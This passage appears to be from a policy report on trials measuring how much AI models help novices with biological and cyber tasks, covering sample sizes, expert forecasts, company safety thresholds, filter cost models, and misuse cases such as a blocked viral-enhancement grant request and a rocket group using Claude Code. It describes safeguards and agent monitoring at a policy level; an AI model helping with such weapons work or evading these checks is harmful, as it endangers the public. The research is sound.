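A registered plan should fix the main outcome, the statistical test and the rules for excluding people. Researchers can still change the plan. Hong and colleagues cut the target for how much virus participants had to produce by 80%, because they hadn't handed out enough supplies to reach the original target. They made the change after the trial but before they learned who was in which arm, so they couldn't have chosen the new target to favour AI.

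Some study plans contain details that are too dangerous to publish. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes keep a secure register and review each design before the data come in. Nobody appears to have set one up for this purpose. Such a register would also show which trials were started but never had their results reported, which matters when a company can choose whether to publish unfavorable results about its own model.

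Published trials often leave out basic facts. One interviewee complained that the documents companies release with their models don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week. McCaslin and colleagues want researchers to report how they defined a novice, what AI training participants had, which models they used, whether safeguards were on, and how large an effect the study could have detected. The 2026 guidelines include a template for the main finding. For the Active Site trial, it would read roughly like this: among novices in the Boston area, eight weeks of access to mid-2025 models changed completion of the core tasks by −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −9.9 to 6.9), compared with the internet alone.

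### How many people a trial needs

That interval is wide because the trial was too small for the success rates it met. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the success rates that researchers expect without and with AI, and $\bar p$ their average. The number of people needed in each arm is roughly

$$n = \frac{\left(z_\alpha\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

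Here $z_\alpha$ depends on how strict the test is and $z_\beta$ on the power, which is the chance that the trial detects a difference of this size if it exists. Hong and colleagues wanted 90% power with a one-sided 5% test, which makes the two values 1.645 and 1.282. They expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, so

$$n = \frac{(1.645 \times 0.646 + 1.282 \times 0.627)^2}{0.216^2} \approx 75.$$

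They aimed for 160 people in total to allow for dropouts, and enrolled 153. The table shows how many people they would have needed under other assumptions, with the same test and power.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Where the figures come from | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | The trial's plan | 75 |
| 12% | 27% | Median forecast | 118 |
| 6.6% | 14.2% | Actual baseline, planned risk ratio | 275 |
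| 8% | 16% | Superforecasters' median forecasts | 281 |
| 5% | 10% | A doubling from a low baseline | 474 |

The third row shows the effect of the error about novices alone. Even if the planners had been right that AI would multiply success by 2.15, their inflated baseline would have led them to recruit about a quarter of the people they needed. For the last row, the more common two-sided 5% test with 80% power gives about 435 people per arm, still nearly six times the number planned. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the baseline they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

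Outside forecasts are worth collecting before anyone fixes the sample size. They might have helped this trial if they had come earlier, but Parry and colleagues say that Active Site first approached them in August 2025, when the trial was already in its second half. If the planners had had the forecasts before recruiting, they would have aimed for 118 participants per arm based on the median forecast, or 281 based on the superforecasters' figures.

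A small pilot wouldn't have been a reliable check. If one person in a pilot of 20 succeeds, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 24%, which includes the planners' 18.8%. If four people in a pilot of 60 succeed, the interval runs from about 3% to 16%, which excludes that rate. Some medical trials instead recruit in waves, check the overall success rate partway through without separating the arms, and recruit more people if it is lower than expected. Active Site couldn't easily do this because everyone started together.

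The size of a trial also depends on the smallest effect that would be worrying. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend planning for that effect with 95% power, and give a fivefold increase as an example. Detecting a rise from 5% to 25% with a two-sided test takes only about 80 people per arm. The Active Site trial was nearly that large, and the upper end of its interval for the risk ratio was 2.62. This is good evidence against a fivefold increase in completion, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. Researchers should decide before recruiting whether a doubling would matter, which depends on how many people would try.

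Researchers disagree about how strict the statistical test should be. The 2026 guidelines call for a P value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because false alarms in a young field can mislead later work. With 80% power, telling 5% from 10% would then take about 740 participants per arm instead of about 435. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in safety research, missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Their view seems better suited to dangerous abilities, since a very strict test makes it easier to dismiss a real effect. But the guidelines soften their rule by recommending that researchers grade the strength of the evidence instead of declaring a pass or a fail.

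*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the report on the ten-person pilot at Los Alamos, rejects statistical power as a goal. It argues that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer, and recommends describing in detail how AI changes people's behaviour. Closely observing ten people can reveal where novices get stuck, but it can't show how often AI gets them past that point, which matters when companies set numerical thresholds for action, as Amazon did.

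### What milestones and pooled results can recover

Researchers can get more information from the same number of people by recording how far each person gets through the task. Suppose AI raises success by a factor of 1.25. If 50% of novices pass a step without AI, a one-sided 5% test with 90% power needs about 270 people per arm to detect the increase to 62.5%. If only 5% finish the whole task without AI, the same test needs about 5,800 per arm to detect the increase to 6.25%.

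Passing a milestone is less relevant to harm than finishing the task, because someone can get halfway to making a virus and never make one. Milestones are most useful when passing them makes success much more likely, which researchers can check using data from the participants who finish. Milestones can also measure the wrong thing, as requests for cloning materials did in the Active Site trial.

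The choice of milestone also affects the result. Hong and colleagues registered one milestone for each task, and the AI arm did better on all of them except virus production, where it did slightly worse. But these milestones came late in each task, so they missed much of the early progress that appeared when the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps. Researchers should include some early steps to capture this progress, and they should fix all the steps in advance because some ways of dividing a task will make AI look more helpful than others.

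Pooling several tasks into one estimate increases precision, but the result then depends on how the researchers combine the tasks. The pooled model for the Active Site trial gave a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task. A cruder method, a precision-weighted average of the logarithms of the five tasks' risk ratios, gives about 1.1. Pipetting dominates that average, and because 78% of the control arm succeeded at it, its ratio could only have reached 1.29 even if everyone in the AI arm had succeeded.

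Hong and colleagues fitted four pooled or separate models and chose one by how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. The models broadly agreed on the overall effect but differed on individual tasks. The pooled figure can help an evaluator judge whether AI helps with laboratory work in general. It is much less useful for judging whether a novice could complete a particular dangerous project, which may depend on the one step where AI doesn't help.

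### Improving expert judgement when a trial is impossible

Evaluators can't run a trial for some questions, because the task is too dangerous or the decision is due too soon. They then have to rely on experts' judgment. The usual remedies for experts' misjudgments are warnings and lists of beginners' mistakes, but these did little in the psychology experiments. Several other methods look more promising, but researchers have tested only parts of them.

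Researchers can collect experts' forecasts before the results are in and score them afterwards. Parry and colleagues showed that this is practical. Experts should forecast both arms and each step separately, because a single figure can look accurate when two errors cancel out. Nobody has tested whether scoring improves the next forecast. After the respondents learned the Active Site results and saw each other's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together, but that doesn't show the estimates became more accurate.

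Evaluators can also change who is on the panel. The Active Site survey gives some support for including superforecasters, but adding people who recently learned the skill is still only a proposal. It might help because the most expert people made the worst predictions in the phone study, and someone who learned cell culture last year may remember what was confusing. However, recent learners have succeeded, so they may know little about the people who gave up.

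Replaying real novices' prompts on a new model takes few resources, and no expert has to imagine what a novice would ask. Rodriguez and colleagues took an early step in this direction when they found that models from 2026 handle poor prompts much better. The method works best for the first message, because later messages respond to the old model's answers and may not make sense if the new model answers differently. Using another model to invent the rest of the conversation is risky, since Oxford's simulated patients did much better than real ones. Researchers have not yet shown that better replies to old prompts lead to more success in the laboratory.

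Having novices operate the model themselves is better still, even if they never carry out the task. Bean and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues have both done this. The same approach could test the planning stage of the Active Site cloning task, which needs only a computer. Of the participants in the AI arm who requested materials, about 48% ended up with a workable plan. If a newer model raised that to 70%, a study with about 84 people per arm would have a 90% chance of detecting the increase, and could take days instead of months. In a study of cyber attacks, novices would direct the agents, which the researchers did themselves in the retest by Sperisen and colleagues.

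Vaccaro and colleagues also propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier trials:

$$U \approx \beta_1 B_1 + \beta_2 B_2 + \dots + \beta_n B_n.$$

$U$ is the predicted risk ratio, each $B$ is a score on one benchmark, and each $\beta$ is the weight that fits past results best. Companies would then run human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction was worrying. The data to fit this proposed formula don't exist yet, because fitting it requires many trials of the same task with different models. The formula could also fail when it is needed most, since one fitted to novices using chatbots could not have predicted what happened when they could hand the work to an agent.

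### Can trials keep up with the models?

METR argues that the field needs more trials because benchmarks no longer provide reassurance. When models scored below experts, a company could cite the gap as evidence of safety. Now that models beat experts on most biology benchmarks, a high score doesn't show how much a novice could do with the model. But companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they can't run a long trial for each release. METR therefore proposes a separate series of trials, about two a year, each covering several models. The results would show how benchmark scores relate to what novices can do, and companies would keep using benchmarks between trials.

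The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to the cost of some benchmarks. METR estimates that one leading virology benchmark cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million. It thinks the main shortage is of people who can run such a study, rather than of money. The METR researcher who makes this argument helped lead the trial, and the post advertises jobs at Active Site. A trial with the 870 participants needed to tell 5% from 10% would cost nearly $11 million at the same average of about $12,400 per participant, though METR says most of the costs are fixed, so the true figure should be lower.

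The obvious objection is that the results are out of date when they arrive. The Active Site trial began in late June 2025 and its paper is dated 18 February 2026, when the models it started with had been in use for at least eight months. If a second trial had started six months after the first and taken as long to publish, evaluators would have been relying on results for models at least 14 months old just before the new results came out. Companies and governments may see results before publication, but they would still wait months. In cyber security, the retest by Sperisen and colleagues superseded the chatbot trial by Aguirre and colleagues within four weeks of the trial's publication.

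That example also shows why an outdated trial can still be useful, since the agent's success would have been much harder to interpret without the human results. Researchers could also reuse the challenges cheaply because they had kept them. The baseline goes out of date more slowly than the results for AI, and METR counts the Active Site baseline among the trial's main benefits. But the baseline will eventually go out of date too, because AI-written material is changing the web that control arms use.

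METR also suggests that, if evaluators need constant evidence, a trial could run continuously, with new participants joining as new models come out. This would shorten the wait for evidence. But if four new frontier models came out in eight weeks, as they did during the Active Site trial, few participants would use any one of them, and the trial could detect only very large effects unless researchers grouped similar models together.

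Even a good series of trials depends on being able to act on results that arrive after release. METR limits its proposal to releases that are at least partly reversible. A company that offers a model through its own service can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a danger, but it can't do that for copies people have already downloaded. For downloadable models, the evidence has to come before release.

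## What the errors mean for biological and cyber risk decisions

Companies often have to decide how to release a model before anyone has finished a trial of it, so they rely on experts' judgement of what novices could do with it. They compare that judgement with the thresholds in their safety framework, a policy that describes which abilities call for extra safeguards. An expert's error changes the decision only if it puts the model on the wrong side of a threshold.

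### Whom the thresholds cover

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a threshold for when a model helps people of limited skill or means with biological weapons. The first row of the table paraphrases Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, and the last row paraphrases Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's threshold, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out what happens when a model reaches it.

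| | Who gets help | What the model would have to do | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Help them significantly to make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Filters conversations, controls access and guards the model against theft |
| OpenAI ("High") | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Give them meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats | Holds back release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
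| Google ("CBRN uplift level 1") | Actors with low to medium resources | Help them enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Releases the model only after a safety case and internal approval |

These groups differ from one another and from the people in the Active Site trial. An English graduate could have joined that trial but falls outside Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions. Google's threshold specifies the attacker's resources, not skill, so it could cover a virologist with little money. A trial of novices is therefore only indirect evidence about Google's threshold.

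OpenAI measures a model's uplift against the tools available in 2021, while Google measures it against a world without generative AI. In the Active Site trial, the control group used the internet of 2025, which may have helped beginners more than the tools of 2021 could. If so, the trial would slightly understate uplift as OpenAI defines it.

None of the three thresholds includes a number, unlike Amazon's rule of 10% of the grading scale, so somebody has to decide what counts as "significant" or "meaningful" help. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* drew partly on expert surveys and internal expert judgement to estimate the harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and it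 calls the estimates "highly uncertain".

Google partly guards against underrating a model by setting "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, to catch a model that might reach one before the next full assessment. In April 2026 it also added a lower level for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. But it may also consider whether rival models are equally capable and less well guarded, in which case its release would add little risk. Two companies could therefore agree about what novices can do with a model and still make different decisions.

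The thresholds also change over time. The October 2024 wording of Anthropic's policy, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The current threshold covers only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The Amazon study found material uplift only for radiological attacks, although it did not test an Anthropic model.

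### Adding safeguards because uplift can't be ruled out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with safeguards it had not used before, including classifiers that block a narrow class of dangerous information. Anthropic later explained that the model's test results had improved so much that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would enable a novice to make a weapon, though it hadn't shown that the model would do so.

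Under this precautionary approach, a company adds safeguards whenever it can't rule uplift out, so a trial that finds no uplift may not change the decision. The Active Site trial, for example, found no increase in completion, but its interval included gains of up to 6.9 percentage points, so it couldn't rule out a gain of 5 points. If a company instead adds safeguards only after proving uplift, experts who overrate novices may cause a false alarm, but a trial can correct them.

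OpenAI also planned safeguards before its models reached its High threshold. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes those plans and the company's expectation that upcoming models would reach that level. OpenAI was worried both about people with minimal expertise recreating known threats and about highly skilled people getting help with bioweapons.

By 2026, Anthropic's main uncertainty had moved to the second group. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, the model had probably crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training. Anthropic still put the catastrophic risk in this category at "very low but not negligible". It decided that the later Mythos 5 couldn't replace scarce weapons specialists, but thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

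Google gave a different answer about its own models. In Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), Helen King of Google DeepMind says that Google's models had not reached the critical level as of July, and that the company wouldn't launch a model at that level without appropriate safeguards. The two companies' conclusions don't necessarily conflict, because their models and thresholds differ.

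Some recent tests don't involve novices. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three that OpenAI reported in November. One tests whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, the model develops new methods for computational biology. The third measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone. We can learn more from these tests about what a model could add to a skilled team than about whether a beginner could follow its advice.

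Safeguards can miss some users even after a developer decides to add them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers didn't run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Better forecasts of what novices can do would not have closed that gap.

### What a wrong forecast costs

A filter that blocks dangerous biology will also block some legitimate research. To see when an error matters, suppose that filters would cost $40 million a year in lost research and would prevent 80% of the extra successful attacks that the unfiltered model would enable. Suppose also that five people a year would use the unfiltered model in a serious attempt at an attack, and that each successful attack would do $2 billion of damage. All of these numbers are invented.

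If the model raises each attacker's chance of success by 1 percentage point, the filters prevent an average of $80 million of damage a year (5 × 1% × 80% × $2 billion). They cost $40 million a year, so they are worth having. If the increase is 0.5 points, the benefit equals the cost. The table shows what happens when a forecast of the uplift is wrong by a factor of two.

| Actual uplift | Forecast uplift | Decision | Loss from the error |
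|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.2 points | No filters, correctly | None |
| 0.3 points | 0.6 points | Filters, wrongly | $16 million |
| 0.8 points | 0.4 points | No filters, wrongly | $24 million |
| 4 points | 2 points | Filters, correctly | None |

A twofold error changes the decision only when the actual uplift is within a factor of two of the break-even point, which here means between 0.25 and 1 point. This is a reason to improve forecasts first for models close to a threshold.

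The two kinds of error also have different worst cases. If $C$ is the cost of the filters and the forecast is wrong by a factor of $k$, then

$$\text{loss from overrating} \le C\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{loss from underrating} \le C\,(k-1).$$

For a twofold error, the loss is at most half the cost of the filters if the evaluator overrates novices, and at most the full cost if the evaluator underrates them. For an eightfold error, these limits rise to seven-eighths of the cost and seven times the cost. The loss from overrating novices can never exceed what the company spends on filters, even if the model doesn't help them at all, but the loss from underrating them has no such limit. Expecting too much of novices, the most common error in the human trials, is therefore the less expensive error in this example. An evaluator who applies lessons from chatbots to agents might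 make the more expensive one.

That conclusion depends on the estimated cost of the filters. If they delay a vaccine, the cost could be far more than $40 million. At $400 million, the break-even uplift rises from 0.5 points to 5, and treating overrating as harmless would be a serious mistake for a company. Companies can reduce the cost by exempting researchers they have checked, as Anthropic does, although the checks take time and may exclude people without a well-known employer.

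With the same numbers, precaution can make sense even when the most likely uplift is zero. Suppose experts think there is a 90% chance that a model adds nothing and a 10% chance that it adds 10 points. The average uplift is then 1 point, so the filters are worth twice their cost. If the chance of a 10-point uplift were only 1%, the average would be 0.1 points and the filters would cost five times what they saved. A company could say "we can't rule it out" in either case, so giving the probability as well would make its decision easier to check.

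Trials can't measure differences as small as the break-even uplift in this example. With the test and power that Hong and colleagues used, detecting an increase from 6.6% to 7.1% would take about 44,000 people per arm. When an uplift that small would justify safeguards, somebody still has to estimate it.

### How the trial changed forecasts of an outbreak

The survey by Parry and colleagues gives some idea of how much weight forecasters put on a trial of novices. They forecast both the trial's results and the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did at least $1 trillion of damage. Laboratory accidents count as well as attacks.

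The median forecast of the risk was 0.3% before the forecasters knew the trial's results and 0.2% afterwards. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Among the 15 who had predicted those results most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. These changes are small compared with the disagreement between forecasters. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

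A fall of a tenth of a percentage point in the risk of an outbreak may still matter to a government. If the outbreak would do $1 trillion of damage, the fall lowers the expected damage by $1 billion. But the survey only shows that forecasters lowered their estimates, and the actual risk may not have fallen.

The forecasters also considered what they would think after a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of the AI arm succeeded, against 5% of the control arm, their median forecast would be 0.7%. It would be 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded, compared with 0.3% if only 5% did. These three forecasts lie close to a straight line:

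$$\text{outbreak risk} \approx 0.2\% + 0.02 \times \text{success rate}.$$

For example, a success rate of 25% gives a risk of 0.2% + 0.5%, or 0.7%. Read literally, the line means that a risk of about 0.2% would remain even if no novice ever succeeded. That is plausible, because skilled attackers and laboratory accidents can also cause outbreaks. Because of this baseline, an error about novices has a proportionally smaller effect on the overall forecast. Someone who expects 10% of novices to succeed when only 5% will has overestimated the success rate by a factor of two, but this raises their forecast of outbreak risk only from 0.3% to 0.4%.

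The forecasts are not fully consistent. Before they knew the results, the forecasters expected 27% of the AI arm to succeed and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%, but when they imagined a future success rate of 25%, they put the risk at 0.7%. These medians may come from different people, which could explain part of the gap. People may also change their answer more when a hypothetical question changes one number than they would if they read the same result in the news.

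In an earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, published in July 2025, experts underestimated how quickly models would gain the relevant knowledge. The median expert didn't expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 appeared to have done so already. The experts also thought that a model this capable would raise the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak from 0.3% to 1.5%. The forecasters in the later survey overestimated what beginners would achieve with that knowledge. Because the two errors push the overall estimate in opposite directions, a company that corrected only one could end up with a worse forecast than before.

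### Are novices the right people to worry about?

The main argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber trained biologists. Suppose a country has 300 million people without advanced training in biology and 200,000 with it, and that one person in a million in each group would try to cause mass deaths. The country would then have, on average, 300 untrained attackers and 0.2 trained ones.

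The untrained attackers outnumber the trained ones by 1,500 to one, but they are also much less likely to succeed. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, and a trained person's from 5% to 20%. The expected number of extra successes is

$$300 \times 0.00009 = 0.027 \qquad\text{for novices and}\qquad 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.030 \qquad\text{for trained people.}$$

The two groups add about the same amount of risk, even though AI multiplied the novices' chances by ten and the trained people's by only four. Small changes to the assumptions would make one group or the other add more. In particular, nobody knows whether trained people are as likely as others to want to do this.

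Some critics argue that novice trials give a warning too late. Trained people can ask better questions and spot bad answers, so a model may help them long before it can help a beginner complete a difficult laboratory task. If companies wait for novices to succeed, models could already have been helping more dangerous people for years. The best-known attackers weren't novices. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees working on biological weapons, and American investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a senior biodefence researcher.

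This history is weaker evidence than it looks because it can't show whom AI would add to the known cases. Before AI, people without training had little chance of getting far, so the known cases would mostly involve trained people even if many more novices wanted to try. Trained people may also gain less from a model at a task they can already do.

Novices may benefit from a model before experts do. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help novices, yet its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that tests clearly put the same model well below the point where it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Which group gains first depends on what each person is trying to do, since a novice who wants to recreate a known weapon may gain from knowledge that a specialist working on something new already has.

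Which group of users a company is most concerned about affects what it blocks. Anthropic's safeguards on its 2025 models mostly targeted information that might help novices recreate known weapons. According to *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026), the company has since added stronger restrictions on biological research that people could also use to make weapons. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has changed in the same direction. According to the policy's list of changes (Anthropic, 2026), in March 2025 the company added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state programmes, and in May 2026 it revised its threshold for new weapons. The revised threshold covers teams with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, and applies to weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

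Researchers have found trials with trained people harder to run, partly because the participants differ so much from one another. A postdoctoral researcher and a professor with 20 years in virology are both experts, but AI may help them in different ways. Researchers could address this by having each person do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and comparing that person's results. Half the participants would use AI on the first task and half on the second, so that practice wouldn't favour either condition.

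### The biology cases in Anthropic's misuse report

Anthropic's September 2026 report is the closest thing to field evidence on this question. It covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including attempts to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes the users as scientists and state-backed research groups, and *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude* (Barmann, 2026) reports that one case involved a foreign military laboratory studying a mosquito-borne virus.

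Ortutay describes a case in which Anthropic's systems blocked a request for Claude's help in writing a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it more harmful. Someone seeking a grant for such work is unlikely to be a novice, so a filter designed around beginners' questions might have missed the request.

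The cases show that trained people seek this kind of help, but they provide much less evidence about uplift. There is no control arm, and a skilled scientist might have written the grant application just as well without Claude. The application also doesn't establish that the applicant wanted a weapon, since scientists sometimes alter viruses to study how they might evolve. Because Anthropic blocked the request, nobody knows what the person would have gained from an answer.

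The cases also can't show that trained people are a bigger danger than novices. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel activity it had found and says the cases aren't typical. A beginner's failed attempt to get dangerous information would probably look too ordinary to include, however often it happened. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse in the report involved Claude Fable or the Mythos-class models, so the report provides little evidence about the company's most capable systems.

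The report's section on conventional weapons shows more clearly how skilled people use a model. A group in northern Yemen that was already working on guided rockets used Claude Code in place of human software engineers. Anthropic blocked many of its requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, which seems to have failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. As far as Anthropic knows, the group didn't produce a working weapon, even with hardware and relevant experience. But it could test the model's advice in a way that few novices could.

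### Cyber decisions when the model does the work

In cyber security, companies have relied less on judgements about novices, because agents can now carry out much of an attack. In April 2026, Anthropic cited a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability as its reason for giving the model only to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their software. This reasoning didn't depend on a trial of beginners. In June, the research group Epoch AI concluded from public evidence that the model was much better at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

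A restricted release protects people from attackers who would have used the model, but it also keeps the model from defenders outside the selected group, a drawback the cost example left out. If a rival releases a similar model a few months later, those defenders will have had less time to prepare. The value of the restriction therefore depends partly on how much the selected organisations fix in the meantime.

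Two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with a different safeguard, classifiers that detect cyber tasks and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks, while Mythos 5 does far better on tests such as exploit development. The safeguard limits what novices can do without requiring a forecast of how well they would prompt the full model. Legitimate security researchers also lose these abilities unless they have special access.

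OpenAI took the precautionary route with its model Astra. Its High threshold for cyber security covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, and its Critical threshold covers models that can attack well-protected systems without human help. Neither depends on the user's skill. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring for risky actions whenever the model was used as an agent. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%.

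On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the model met the threshold, the first to do so. By OpenAI's own assessment, the precautions weren't a false alarm. If OpenAI had waited for a firm conclusion before taking them, the work would have continued under weaker rules for another three and a half weeks. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework by 1 September, but it doesn't appear to have published a new version as of early December.

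Judging what novices can do still matters for cyber attacks in which the user has to choose a target or avoid detection. For simpler attacks, a company can use the agent's own success rate as its estimate for novices, as RAND in effect did in its retest. If at least half of novices can install an agent and keep it running, and the agent does the rest, that estimate will be at most double the true rate. In the cost example, a company that overrated novices by a factor of two would lose no more than half the cost of the filters.
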